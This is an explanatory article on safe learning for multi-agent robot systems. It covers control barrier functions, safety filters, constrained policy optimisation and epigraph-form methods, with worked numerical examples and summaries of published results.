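# Safe learning for multi-agent systems in close interaction

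## What it means for learned controllers to share a space safely

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers that act in the same environment, where the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do at the same time. Delivery drones in a shared corridor, search-and-rescue robots and cars at a junction are examples, and these agents can also collide. Engineers used to write the controllers of such machines by hand, but many now let the machines learn. An agent tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts its controller towards the actions that worked. Safe learning for multi-agent systems tries to keep the benefits of learning while avoiding crashes, both during training and in use.

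Safety has a narrow meaning in this field. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers only the physical safety of the agents, which mostly means keeping a minimum distance from each other and from obstacles. The survey distinguishes safety from liveness, the property that something good eventually happens, such as every robot reaching its goal. A team that never moves is safe but has no liveness, so a collision count alone is not enough to evaluate a controller.

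### Agents, observations and rewards

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, models a cooperative team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The state is the full description of the scene, which for robots is typically every position and velocity. Each agent receives only a local observation, such as its own laser scan, and all agents choose their actions at the same moment. The joint action (the list of everyone's actions) determines the probabilities of the next state, and the team receives a reward, a single number that measures how well it is doing. An agent's policy is the function that turns its observations into actions, today usually a neural network.

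Reinforcement learning searches for policies with the highest expected sum of rewards over time, often weighting later rewards less with a discount factor just below 1. Many algorithms train two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the future reward from a given situation. Training gathers experience, adjusts the critic to better match the rewards received, and shifts the actor towards actions that turned out better than the critic estimated.

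Local observation makes it much harder for learned controllers to share a space safely. One laser scan does not show how fast a neighbour is moving, so a good policy has to use a history of observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. By Amato's counting formula, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 7 possible histories over three steps and therefore 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. Two such agents have 16,384 joint policies, and one more step raises that to about 1.07 billion. Nobody searches every policy for a real robot. Learning algorithms return policies that score well, with no proof that they are the best or that they avoid any particular state, so a safety proof usually requires added structure.

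If the agents have separate aims, each has its own reward, and the model becomes a stochastic game. *Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems* (Berducci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts from such a game and designs a controller for one agent, called the ego agent. The other agents follow policies whose parameters the ego agent cannot observe.

Designers must also choose what information agents can use during training and execution. A central computer could read every observation and command every agent, but Amato points out that its action and observation spaces grow exponentially with the size of the team. Alternatively, each agent can learn alone from its own experience. The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm may use any information during training, including the true state and the other agents' policies, but afterwards each agent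 acts on its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes the main policy-gradient version, in which one critic learns the value of the joint situation and is used to update a separate actor for each agent. A survey of transport applications, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), calls this approach the dominant model in current research, but adds that it needs central infrastructure during training, which privacy or a fully distributed setting may rule out. The approach also leaves a safety problem, because a critic with access to the joint state can assign a low value to a near miss at a blind corner, but the actor still cannot see round the corner during execution.

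### Why another agent is harder than an obstacle

Garg and colleagues class obstacle avoidance as a local property, one that can be expressed for each agent separately, because a wall restricts one robot at a time. The distance between two robots is a global property because it depends on their joint state, and neither robot controls it alone. Suppose robot A can safely move forward half a metre only if robot B stays put. The safety of A's move then depends on what B does. A requirement like this, which applies to two agents jointly, is a pair constraint.

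Other agents are harder to plan around than a moving obstacle with a known path, because they change their paths in response to the robot. Berducci and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated crowd of robots. They gave the ego robot a safety filter, which overrides dangerous commands, and varied only the coefficient that sets how boldly the filter lets it move. With some values, the ego robot's cautious manoeuvres kept it from ever reaching its goal, while with others the same controller got through, because the other robots' reactions cleared or blocked its path. The best value depended on how many robots there were and how much distance the others tried to keep, which an engineer cannot count on knowing in advance.

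Safety is harder to ensure when robots don't know each other's aims. Robots can exchange plans within one company's fleet but generally not on a public road or a race track, where competitors may have good reason to hide their strategy. Berducci and colleagues accept that limited information about the other agents rules out a full safety guarantee, so they aim for a low rate of violations instead.

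When the other agents are also learning, every update to one agent's policy changes the environment in which the rest are training, so a manoeuvre that was safe against their earlier policies may fail against their current ones. Even after training stops, each policy has only been trained alongside a particular set of agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties* (2020) describes policies from multi-agent reinforcement learning as lacking formal guarantees and therefore prone to collide in new environments.

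A team of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so three agents have 3 pair constraints and twenty have 190, with each of the twenty involved in 19. Garg and colleagues report a matching pattern for methods that only penalise collisions in the reward. These methods operate safely with a few agents, but their violation rates exceed 3% with 8 agents in one study and with 20 in another. A robot moving in the plane also has only two control dimensions, which limits how many constraints it can satisfy at once. The proof in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) assumes that the number of constraints at their limit at the same time is no greater than the number of control dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a planar robot with three neighbours exactly at the minimum distance.

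### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use "safe" to mean different levels of assurance. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) distinguish three: constraints that a method encourages but does not guarantee, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that always hold.

At the lowest level, reinforcement learning usually works with a limit on expected accumulated cost. Alongside the reward r, the designer defines a cost c, for example 1 for every step in which two robots are too close, and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy

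E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over many runs and d is the budget. This is a constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the prevalent formalism in the field. A probability limit asks something else, that a violation happen in no more than, say, 5% of runs. The strictest reading allows no violation at any step.

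The three standards can give different results for the same robots. Suppose the budget is d = 1. Team A comes too close for one step in every run. Team B has no violations in 98 of every 100 runs and 50 violating steps in each of the other two. Both teams have an expected cost of 1, so both meet the budget. Team B also meets a 5% limit on the probability of any violation, but team A does not, because it violates in every run. Neither team meets the every-step standard.

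Garg and colleagues treat a budget on the number of unsafe steps, set between 0 and 1, as a limit on probability. The expected number of unsafe steps is an upper bound on the probability of at least one, so a team that keeps the expected number below 0.05 also keeps the probability below 5%. The reverse need not hold. Team B, for example, has a probability of 2% but an expected number of 1. With a budget of zero the two limits are equivalent, because the number of unsafe steps is never negative and can average zero only if violations have probability zero.

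A probability limit also needs to specify what it covers. Brunke and colleagues set theirs for each constraint at each time step. If a constraint is met with 99% probability at each step, and the steps are independent, it will be met throughout a 100-step run only 37% of the time. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) requires a minimum probability of safety for each pair of robots. With 190 pairs and a 0.1% risk for each, the chance that at least one pair violates the safety condition could be as high as 19%.

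It also matters whether a controller is safe during learning or only afterward. Brunke and colleagues want safety in both phases, since a robot that learns on real hardware can wreck it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues include both phases in their definition of safe reinforcement learning. A crash in a simulator does no damage, so researchers who train there can focus on the safety of the final policy alone. They then have to show that the policy behaves the same way on real machines, which Brunke and colleagues describe as a research area in itself. Garg and colleagues note that a filter that exists before training starts can protect both phases. Methods that reach a safe policy gradually offer much less protection until then.

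### The barrier condition

To keep a system safe at every step, control theory uses a single condition on the current step instead of a separate requirement for every future moment.

Safety can be defined with a function h of the joint state s that is nonnegative exactly when s violates no requirement. For two robots that must stay at least 1 m apart, h can be their distance minus 1 m. The states with h(s) ≥ 0 make up the safe set. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) ensure safety by guaranteeing that the safe set is forward invariant, which means that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

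Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, took an existing tool for continuous time, the control barrier function, and extended it to systems that move in steps. In the form that Berducci and colleagues use, every step has to satisfy

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(sₜ),

where the barrier rate γ is a number from 0 to 1. It caps the fraction of h that the agents may use up in one step. At γ = 0 the value of h may not fall at all. At γ = 1 the agents may go straight to the edge of the safe set, though not over it. The function h counts as a control barrier function if every state in the safe set leaves some admissible action that meets the condition. Until somebody has proved this, h is only a candidate.

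Invariance takes two lines. Applying the condition t times in a row gives

h(sₜ) ≥ (1 − γ) h(sₜ₋₁) ≥ (1 − γ)² h(sₜ₋₂) ≥ … ≥ (1 − γ)ᵗ h(s₀).

Since 1 − γ is not negative and the system starts with h(s₀) ≥ 0, the last term is never negative, so h(sₜ) is never negative either. Berducci and colleagues show that the argument still holds if γ changes from state to state, which allows safety margins to adapt to the other agents.

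The proof is this short because it assumes that the model correctly predicts the next state, which in a team depends on everyone's actions, and that an admissible action exists at every step. It also leaves out chance. Luo and colleagues assume that sensor errors and gusts of wind stay within known bounds, so they can require safety in the worst case, though they warn that this tends to make the robots overcautious. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, safety at every step can't be guaranteed with certainty, so *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) derives bounds on the probability of staying safe instead.

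### The filter

A policy that learned only to collect reward has no reason to respect the barrier condition. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It takes the nominal action, the one the policy proposes, and puts in its place the closest action that meets the condition:

minimise ‖a − a_nom‖² over the admissible actions a, subject to h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(s).

The model f predicts the next state. If the nominal action already meets the condition, it is the closest permitted action, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

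If the constraint is linear in the action, this is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In continuous time, the constraint is linear for robots whose equations of motion are linear in the control input, which is a wide class. In discrete time, it generally isn't linear. Agrawal and Sreenath found that the problem then becomes a nonlinear program. Berducci and colleagues still call theirs a "quadratic program", but note that it is typically non-convex, so a solver may miss the best solution.

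*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) handles a whole team by writing one linear constraint for each pair of robots and having a central computer find the smallest total correction to all the robots' commands that satisfies every constraint. Such filters run on real robots. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that outside researchers operate remotely, where a pairwise barrier filter checks their commands more than 30 times a second. In one demonstration, ten small robots swap positions with the filter active.

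### Two robots on a line

Let two robots face each other on a line, 4 m apart, with a minimum distance of 1 m, so that h = 3. With γ = 0.2, h must be at least 2.4 after the next step, and the gap may close by 0.6 m. With γ = 0.8, h may drop to 0.6, and the gap may close by 2.4 m. If the robots use up the whole allowance at every step, the gap shrinks like this:

| Step | Gap with γ = 0.2 | Gap with γ = 0.8 |
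|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 m | 4.00 m |
| 1 | 3.40 m | 1.60 m |
| 2 | 2.92 m | 1.12 m |
| 3 | 2.54 m | 1.02 m |
| 10 | 1.32 m | 1.00 m |

Neither column falls below 1 m, but the bold pair gets close to 1 m sooner, which leaves it almost no margin if the model is slightly wrong. Closing 0.6 m in one step means a speed of 0.6 m/s if the step lasts a second, but 6 m/s if it lasts a tenth of a second, so values of γ are not comparable between systems with different step lengths.

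With γ = 0.2, the two robots must share the 0.6 m allowance. Suppose the left robot's policy proposes an advance of 0.8 m and the right robot's proposes 0.2 m, which together exceed the allowance by 0.4 m. A central filter that minimises the sum of squared corrections takes 0.2 m from each, so the left robot moves 0.6 m and the right one stands still. Without a central computer, the robots can use a split fixed beforehand. If each may advance up to 0.3 m, the left robot moves 0.3 m, the right one moves 0.2 m as proposed, and 0.1 m of the allowance goes unused. The pair stays safe because the two shares never total more than 0.6 m, but the fixed split restricts movement more than necessary.

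The allowance can also be divided unequally. Wang and colleagues divide it in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits, reasoning that the more agile robot should get the larger part of the permitted commands. If the left robot can accelerate three times as hard as the right one, the shares become 0.45 m and 0.15 m. Any such division is safe as long as both robots stick to it.

If the right robot has agreed to nothing, the left robot can advance at most 0.6 m minus the distance the right one advances. It can advance up to 0.6 m if the right robot stands still, must stop if the right robot advances 0.6 m, and must back away by 0.2 m if the right robot advances 0.8 m. If a third robot is close behind, the left robot may have no room to back away, and then the filter has no solution.

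### Robots with momentum

The robots on the line have single-integrator motion, in which the action sets the velocity and the position changes accordingly. Cars and drones are closer to a double integrator, in which the action sets the acceleration and the velocity carries over from one step to the next. This difference determines which functions can serve as h. Two double-integrator robots that are 1.2 m apart satisfy a minimum distance of 1 m, but if they are approaching each other fast enough, even full braking can't keep them 1 m apart. Distance minus 1 m is therefore not a control barrier function for these robots, because in some states with h ≥ 0, no action can keep h ≥ 0.

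Wang and colleagues deal with this by making the safety requirement stricter: a pair has to be able to brake to a relative standstill before it reaches the minimum distance. If the robots approach each other at speed v and can brake at αᵢ and αⱼ, they need a distance of v² / 2(αᵢ + αⱼ) to stop. Solving for the highest permissible speed gives

h = √( 2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(distance − minimum distance) ) − v.

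If two robots are 4 m apart and each can brake at 1 m/s², they can safely approach each other at a closing speed of up to 3.5 m/s if both brake, but only 2.4 m/s if just one does. At 3 m/s, safety depends on whether the other robot will brake, which no sensor measures.

The motion here is simple enough to find such a function by hand, but Garg and colleagues know of no general method for constructing control barrier functions for multi-agent systems.

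### Four approaches and what divides them

Constrained learning adds the safety requirement to the training objective, usually as a limit on expected cost, so that the policy itself learns to keep a safe distance. Safety filters let the policy pursue its reward and correct unsafe actions just before the robot carries them out. Learned safety functions replace the hand-built h with a neural network, typically trained alongside the policy. Adaptive margins keep the barrier condition but vary γ with the situation, so that an agent can move more boldly among cooperative neighbours than among others.

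According to Garg and colleagues, constrained learning, filters and learned safety functions all offer guarantees in theory, but only the guarantees of filters also hold in practice. Filters need a model of how the robots move and often an expert to construct h. Choi, Aloor and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, say that the rigorous guarantees of barrier functions hold only for interactions among a small number of robots. Kushwaha and Biron list infeasible filters and deadlock, in which robots stay safe but block one another, among the open problems. Researchers disagree about what a robot should do when its constraints conflict, and about whether a policy trained behind a filter can later work without it. They also disagree about how much anyone can promise about agents that someone else controls, and how far results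 from simulators and small laboratory teams carry over to larger groups and real traffic.

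## Safety as a constraint in the learning objective

Constrained learning lets agents learn safety from experience, just as they learn the task. The designer decides which events are unsafe and how much each one counts toward the safety limit, but does not need equations of motion or a hand-built function h. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) introduced two standard algorithms of this kind in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*. They object that safety methods from control theory tend to rely on specific assumptions about the state space and the dynamics.

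Proponents also expect agents trained this way to cooperate better. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) warn that agents using a safety filter may stop cooperating or end up in deadlock. Agents trained with the safety constraint can learn to make room for each other. In one of the paper's experiments, three small drones learned to fly through a narrow corridor one after another and cover the goals on the far side, without being assigned individual goals.

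### A budget for every agent

Gu and colleagues extend the constrained Markov decision process to a team and call the result a constrained Markov game. All agents share one reward, but each agent i has its own cost cᵢ and its own budget dᵢ. It may have several of each. A joint policy is feasible if every agent satisfies

E[ cᵢ(s₀, aᵢ₀) + β cᵢ(s₁, aᵢ₁) + β² cᵢ(s₂, aᵢ₂) + … ] ≤ dᵢ,

where aᵢₜ is agent i's action at step t and β is the discount factor.

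Each cost depends on the state and the agent's own action, so other agents affect it only by changing later states. If robot B drives into robot A's path, A incurs the cost one step later, when the gap has closed. Gu and colleagues compare this to a car that runs a red light, which may endanger nobody at that moment but can disturb traffic and cause an accident soon afterwards. To reduce its expected cost, A has to learn how B tends to move, which is how a constraint on the pair enters the learning problem.

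### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to handle the budget is to give violations a price. The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with

maximise J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

where J is the expected reward of the joint policy π, J_c is its expected cost and λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. For a fixed λ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The difficulty lies in finding the right λ: if the price is too low, the agents exceed the budget, and if it is too high, they give up reward for safety that nobody asked for.

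The algorithm therefore adjusts the price as it learns. It runs the current policies and measures their reward and cost. It then improves the policies on the penalised reward, and finally it updates the multiplier with the rule that Kushwaha and colleagues derive,

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c − d)),

where α is a step size. The price rises while the team is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose two robots share a doorway and b measures how boldly they drive. Driving with boldness b earns a reward of 10b − b²/2 and produces b steps per run in which the robots are too close. The budget is 5. For a given λ the best boldness is 10 − λ, and in each round of training the robots move halfway from their current boldness towards it. They start at b = 10 with λ = 0 and α = 0.5, so the first update gives λ = 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 2.5. If both updates always use the values from the previous round,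 training goes like this:

| Round | Expected cost (budget 5) | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 5.9 | 4.1 |

The correct solution has a cost of 5 and a multiplier of 5, but training swings above and below these values. When the cost first reaches the budget, in round 4, the multiplier has accumulated all the earlier excesses and is at 7.8, which makes the robots too cautious. The multiplier then falls while the cost is under budget. By round 10 the cost is back at 5, but the multiplier is too low to hold it there, and the robots break the limit again. The oscillation occurs because the multiplier responds to past violations and the policies adjust only gradually to the multiplier. In this example each swing is smaller than the last, but the swings would not die out if α were 1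 or more.

A very small step size α avoids the swings but leaves the multiplier almost where it started. Zhang, So and colleagues found a step size of 10⁻⁷ in the official implementation of MAPPO-Lagrangian, Gu and colleagues' Lagrangian algorithm, so the starting value largely decides the outcome. In their tests, starting the multiplier at λ = 1 generally gave good task performance with frequent violations, while starting it at λ = 5 gave safety with poor task performance. Training became less stable when they raised the step size to 0.003. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by contrast, says that the algorithm's adaptive multiplier avoids the sensitivity to the starting value that affects other Lagrangian methods.

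A budget of zero causes a different problem. The measured cost is never negative, so J_c − d is never negative, and the multiplier can rise but never fall. Every violation during training, even an early one, raises the multiplier permanently. The multiplier also scales the policy's updates, so eventually a single violation can cause a very large change in the policy. Zhang, So and colleagues say this is why the performance of Lagrangian methods drops suddenly when the designer allows no violations.

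### Updating one agent at a time

Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) limits how much the policies may change in one iteration, so that estimates made with the old policies remain roughly valid for the new ones. This limit, called the trust region, is set using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. MACPO does not carry a multiplier over from one iteration to the next.

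In each iteration, the algorithm uses data from the current policies to estimate how much better or worse than average each action is, for both reward and cost. It then puts the agents in a random order. The first agent picks the new policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay inside the trust region and keep its estimated cost within its limit. Each later agent does the same, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it.

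Updating the agents in turn prevents a common failure of simultaneous learning. Suppose two robots are waiting on either side of a doorway. Each correctly estimates that it would gain by going first if the other kept waiting. If both update at once, both go and they block the door. If they update in turn, the second robot's update accounts for the first robot going, so waiting becomes its better choice.

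The order of updates doesn't protect the cost in the same way. An agent's cost estimate still assumes the old policies of all the others, and the algorithm covers the difference with a safety allowance. Gu and colleagues prove that

new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν × (sum of all agents' KL changes),

where each KL change is the largest over all states and ν = 4β·A/(1 − β)², with A the largest effect that any single action has on the expected cost. Agents that update early use up part of the allowance, and those that follow must make do with the rest.

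They use this bound to prove their main theorem, which is that if the agents follow the procedure exactly, the expected reward never falls from one iteration to the next and every agent's expected cost stays within its budget at every iteration. The team would then explore only with feasible policies. For a robot that learns on real hardware, this is a much stronger guarantee than a multiplier can provide.

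This makes learning very slow. With β = 0.96 and A = 1, ν is 2,400. If a team is 1 unit under budget and the estimated change in cost is zero, the KL changes of all agents may sum to at most 1/2,400, or about 0.0004. An agent that draws its action from a normal distribution can then shift its average action by roughly 3% of the standard deviation, and only if no other agent changes.

The practical algorithm can't compute the largest KL change over all states, so it limits the average over sampled states, with a fixed cap in place of the theorem's penalty. It also replaces the reward and the costs with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. These changes can produce a policy that exceeds the cost budget, in which case MACPO takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which uses MACPO as a baseline, cites sampling error and a limited search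 for the step size as further reasons why practical updates don't guarantee that every run is safe.

Another gap is that the theorem can hold from the first iteration only if the first policy already meets the constraints, and a network with random weights usually doesn't. Gu and colleagues allow unsafe starting policies and report that both of their algorithms quickly learn to meet the constraints. They tested the algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents, such as a four-legged "ant" that has to avoid unsafe areas, and on a task in which two arms fit a peg into a hole. Over five random seeds, safety costs fell to zero or almost zero, while three algorithms without constraints violated the limits heavily. Neither constrained algorithm earned more reward on any task than HAPPO, the strongest of these three. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO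 and needs less computation, but it had small violations early in training, whereas MACPO's cost fell steadily.

### Learning from nearby agents

In Gu and colleagues' theory, every policy takes the full state as input, and training needs information about the whole team. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that these requirements limit such methods to small teams with good communication, partly because the safety constraints link all agents.

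Their version treats the team as a network, with a link between any two agents that affect each other directly. Each agent estimates the value of its actions using only data from agents within κ links. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) uses the same idea with a multiplier, so that each agent can update its policy using only information from its neighbourhood. In a line of 100 vehicles with κ = 3, a vehicle in the middle would need data from six others instead of 99.

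Ignoring agents more than κ links away introduces an error. Zhang, Li and colleagues derive an upper limit on the information lost and combine it with the trust-region bound to guarantee performance for local updates. This limit is only useful if influence fades with distance. In a traffic jam, one braking car can stop dozens behind it, so a small κ may leave out the braking car. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) also uses local observations in a constrained method, but lets agents pass messages over several links so that they can still receive information from further away.

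### Where simultaneous learners can drift

Agents that learn at the same time can cycle without ever settling on a joint policy, because each agent's update changes the environment for the others. In *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions* (2023), Czechowski and Oliehoek set a more modest goal than convergence, which is to confine learning to a trapping region. This is a set of joint policies that the learning process can't leave once it is inside. The idea is again forward invariance, applied to the policies during training instead of to the robots' positions.

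Suppose two robots each learn an approach speed, and each robot's learning rule lowers its speed whenever that speed reaches 0.6 m/s while the other robot's is anywhere from 0 to 0.6 m/s. Neither robot can then be the first to exceed 0.6 m/s, so their closing speed stays at or below 1.2 m/s, even if both speeds keep changing forever. This assumes the learning steps are too small to jump past 0.6 m/s.

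To verify such a region when the learning rule is known, Czechowski and Oliehoek divide it into ever smaller pieces and check which way learning moves the policies in each. When the rule is unknown, they use sampling, which can miss places where the policies leave the region. One of their tests used traffic lights at four simulated junctions. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of policy parameters, so an exhaustive check is infeasible for a neural network with thousands of weights. The region only limits where the policies can go, so someone must still show that every joint policy inside it is safe.

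### Searching for a bound on the task cost

Zhang, So and colleagues aim for zero violations and rewrite the problem to avoid the rising multiplier. Let J(π) now be the task cost, such as the team's total distance from its goals. Let v(π) be the worst violation by any agent at any step, which is positive if any agent was unsafe and zero or negative otherwise. The problem is to minimise J subject to v ≤ 0.

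The epigraph form introduces a number z as an upper bound on the task cost and looks for the smallest z for which

min over π of max{ v(π), J(π) − z } ≤ 0.

The maximum is at most zero only if the policy is safe and its task cost is no more than z. With three candidate policies, the search looks like this:

| Policy | J | v | Maximum at z = 3 | Maximum at z = 5 | Maximum at z = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
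| Bold | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Balanced | 5 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Timid | 8 | −0.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

At z = 3 no policy reaches zero, and the unsafe policy comes closest. At z = 5 the balanced policy just reaches zero, so it is the solution. At z = 9 the timid policy has the lowest value, so setting the bound too high makes the team more cautious than it needs to be. Like the multiplier λ, z balances task and safety, but the formula subtracts z, whereas the Lagrangian multiplies by λ. A large z therefore doesn't enlarge the policy's updates, and Zhang, So and colleagues attribute smoother training to this.

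Their algorithm, Def-MARL, draws z at random during training and learns a policy that takes z as an extra input. As a run proceeds, z shrinks by the task cost already incurred, so it represents the team's remaining budget. Each agent also learns to predict its own worst future violation from what it observes and what its neighbours send. After training, each agent searches for the smallest z at which it predicts no violation, and agents that can communicate adopt the largest value among them. Zhang, So and colleagues prove that this gives the same z as a central computation, provided that different values of z lead to different costs.

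Experiments compared Def-MARL with fixed penalties and MAPPO-Lagrangian on eight simulated tasks, with three random seeds and 32 starting positions. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and had much lower task costs, with the same settings throughout. In the six tasks with three double-integrator agents, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for the whole run when they did not exchange their values of z, compared with 96.9% to 99.0% when they did.

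The objective requires zero violations, but the learned predictions contain errors, so Def-MARL needs a safety margin. In a task where three agents had to form a line, 93.4% of agents stayed safe without one. A margin of 0.4 raised this to 98.6%, and a margin of 0.5 to 100%, while the average task cost rose by about a quarter. These percentages are shares of agents, not of runs. After training with 8 agents, Def-MARL kept 99.5% of agents safe in a team of 512 at the same density, which still means two or three unsafe agents in an average run. Memory limits restricted training to teams of at most 16 agents.

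The drone experiments compared Def-MARL with model predictive control, a standard technique that uses a model of the dynamics to plan several steps ahead and replans continually. In the corridor, Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 starting positions. A central planner never succeeded until the researchers assigned a goal to each drone, which raised its success rate to 87.5%. Separate planners on each drone, also with assigned goals, reached 62.5%. With seven drones in the same space, Def-MARL succeeded in all nine attempts. In another task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close. Def-MARL lost sight of the target for an average of 86 steps, compared with 206 for the central planner and 251 for the separate ones.

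These results support the claim that learned policies can cooperate well without a model of the dynamics. They are weaker evidence about rare accidents, since 16 successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 17%. Zhang, So and colleagues also leave sensor noise, disturbances and communication delays out of their framework, and they state that the safety guarantee no longer holds when training finds only an approximate solution.

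### Continuous time

A controller that decides ten times a second treats each tenth of a second as a single step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, argue that this works poorly for fast or irregularly timed decisions, and they extend the epigraph form to continuous time. In continuous time, the value of a state satisfies a differential equation, and a neural network can learn the value by fitting that equation. A hard constraint normally ruins the fit because the value jumps where safety ends and networks are bad at learning jumps, but the epigraph form removes the jump.

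They also change how the algorithm finds z. They argue that using random values of z during training adds noise to the policy updates, and that searching for z at every step during execution is too slow for real-time control. Their method computes the best z during training from two networks, one that predicts the task cost and one that predicts the worst violation. The finished policy no longer needs z as an input, so it runs faster, but an operator can't make the team more cautious after training by raising z, as they can with Def-MARL.

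In simulations of navigation tasks and robot bodies, the method had nearly the lowest task cost and violation rate in every scenario, compared with MACPO, two Lagrangian methods, a version of Def-MARL and a learned barrier function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues count a run as a violation if anything goes wrong at any point, which is stricter than counting individual agents. When they deliberately set z too low, violations rose sharply and task cost fell slightly, and when they set it too high, the team became safer but slower, as in the table above. The version of Def-MARL often got stuck in poor solutions. This doesn't contradict its developers' reports of stable training, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues had adapted all the alternatives to continuous time. They ran no tests on physical robots.

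### Predicted hazards and written rules

Ordinary constrained methods react to costs after they occur. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) instead trains each agent to predict whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the predicted risk passes a threshold, the agent posts a short message on a shared board with its state, its intention and a signal for whether it will give way. The other agents read the most relevant messages before they act. The policies learn with a Lagrangian multiplier.

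On four tasks in which the agents are parts of one simulated body with a speed limit, Co2PO's best policies within budget received about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Co2PO's average final cost was 12.3 and MAPPO-Lagrangian's was 1.5, both within the budget of 25. Training Co2PO without hazard prediction had the largest effect on one of the ant tasks, where it cut the reward from 1,468 to 566 and raised the final cost above the budget. On two harder navigation tasks with hazards in a shared space, all five algorithms in the comparison, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, ended with average costs between 47 and 87, and none met the budget at any point. A constraint in the objective therefore does not ensure that training will find a policy that satisfies it.

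Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language constraints (SMALL) lets the designer state constraints in ordinary language instead of writing a cost function. A fine-tuned language model converts a written rule, such as an instruction to keep away from other robots, into a numerical representation, which training uses to discourage behaviour that breaks the rule. The paper introduces LaMaSafe, a set of tasks with written constraints, and reports fewer violations at comparable rewards. If the language model represents a rule incorrectly, however, the agents will learn to follow the wrong rule.

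### Violations during training and violations on average

One objection is that agents have to violate a constraint to learn it. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a team that has never collided has seen only zeros, and its cost critic will tend to predict zero for a near miss as well as for an empty road. Training in a simulator makes the collisions harmless but brings back the need for a model, which constrained learning was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to write the equations of motion into the simulator, even though the learning algorithm itself doesn't use them.

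Patel and Truong accept early violations in exchange for faster learning, but concede that these may be unacceptable in some real systems. In their detailed results, the highest average cost measured during training was between 126 and 154 on the four speed-limit tasks, though their summary table gives an average of 231. MAPPO-Lagrangian's average cost never exceeded 4 on the same tasks and was within budget from the first evaluation, so large violations are not always necessary. These measurements come from separate evaluation runs without random exploration, so the robots may have done worse while they were learning.

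A graded cost answers the objection better. Def-MARL learns from a function that measures how far an agent is from violating a constraint. If the limit is 1 m, a pass at 1.1 m gives it more information about danger than a pass at 5 m, even though neither violates the limit. The network still has to extrapolate to states it has never visited. MACPO's theorem would limit the cost throughout training, but only if the team starts with a feasible policy and updates it in steps too small to be practical.

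The other objection is that an average limit permits individual collisions and can even reward them. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy in a constrained Markov decision process may have to be random to reach its limits exactly. Suppose a cautious policy earns a reward of 5 and never causes a collision, while a reckless one earns 9 and causes ten collisions per run. If the limit is an average of one collision per run, the best mixture of the two is reckless in one run out of ten. This mixture satisfies the constraint and earns 5.4 on average, so the optimal behavior includes runs with ten collisions each.

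Common design choices loosen the limit further. Patel and Truong average the cost over the agents, so six violations by one member of a team of six count as one. They also train with a discount factor of 0.96, at which a collision 100 steps ahead has less than 2% of the weight of a collision now. A policy can therefore have a low measured cost and still lead to violations later in the run.

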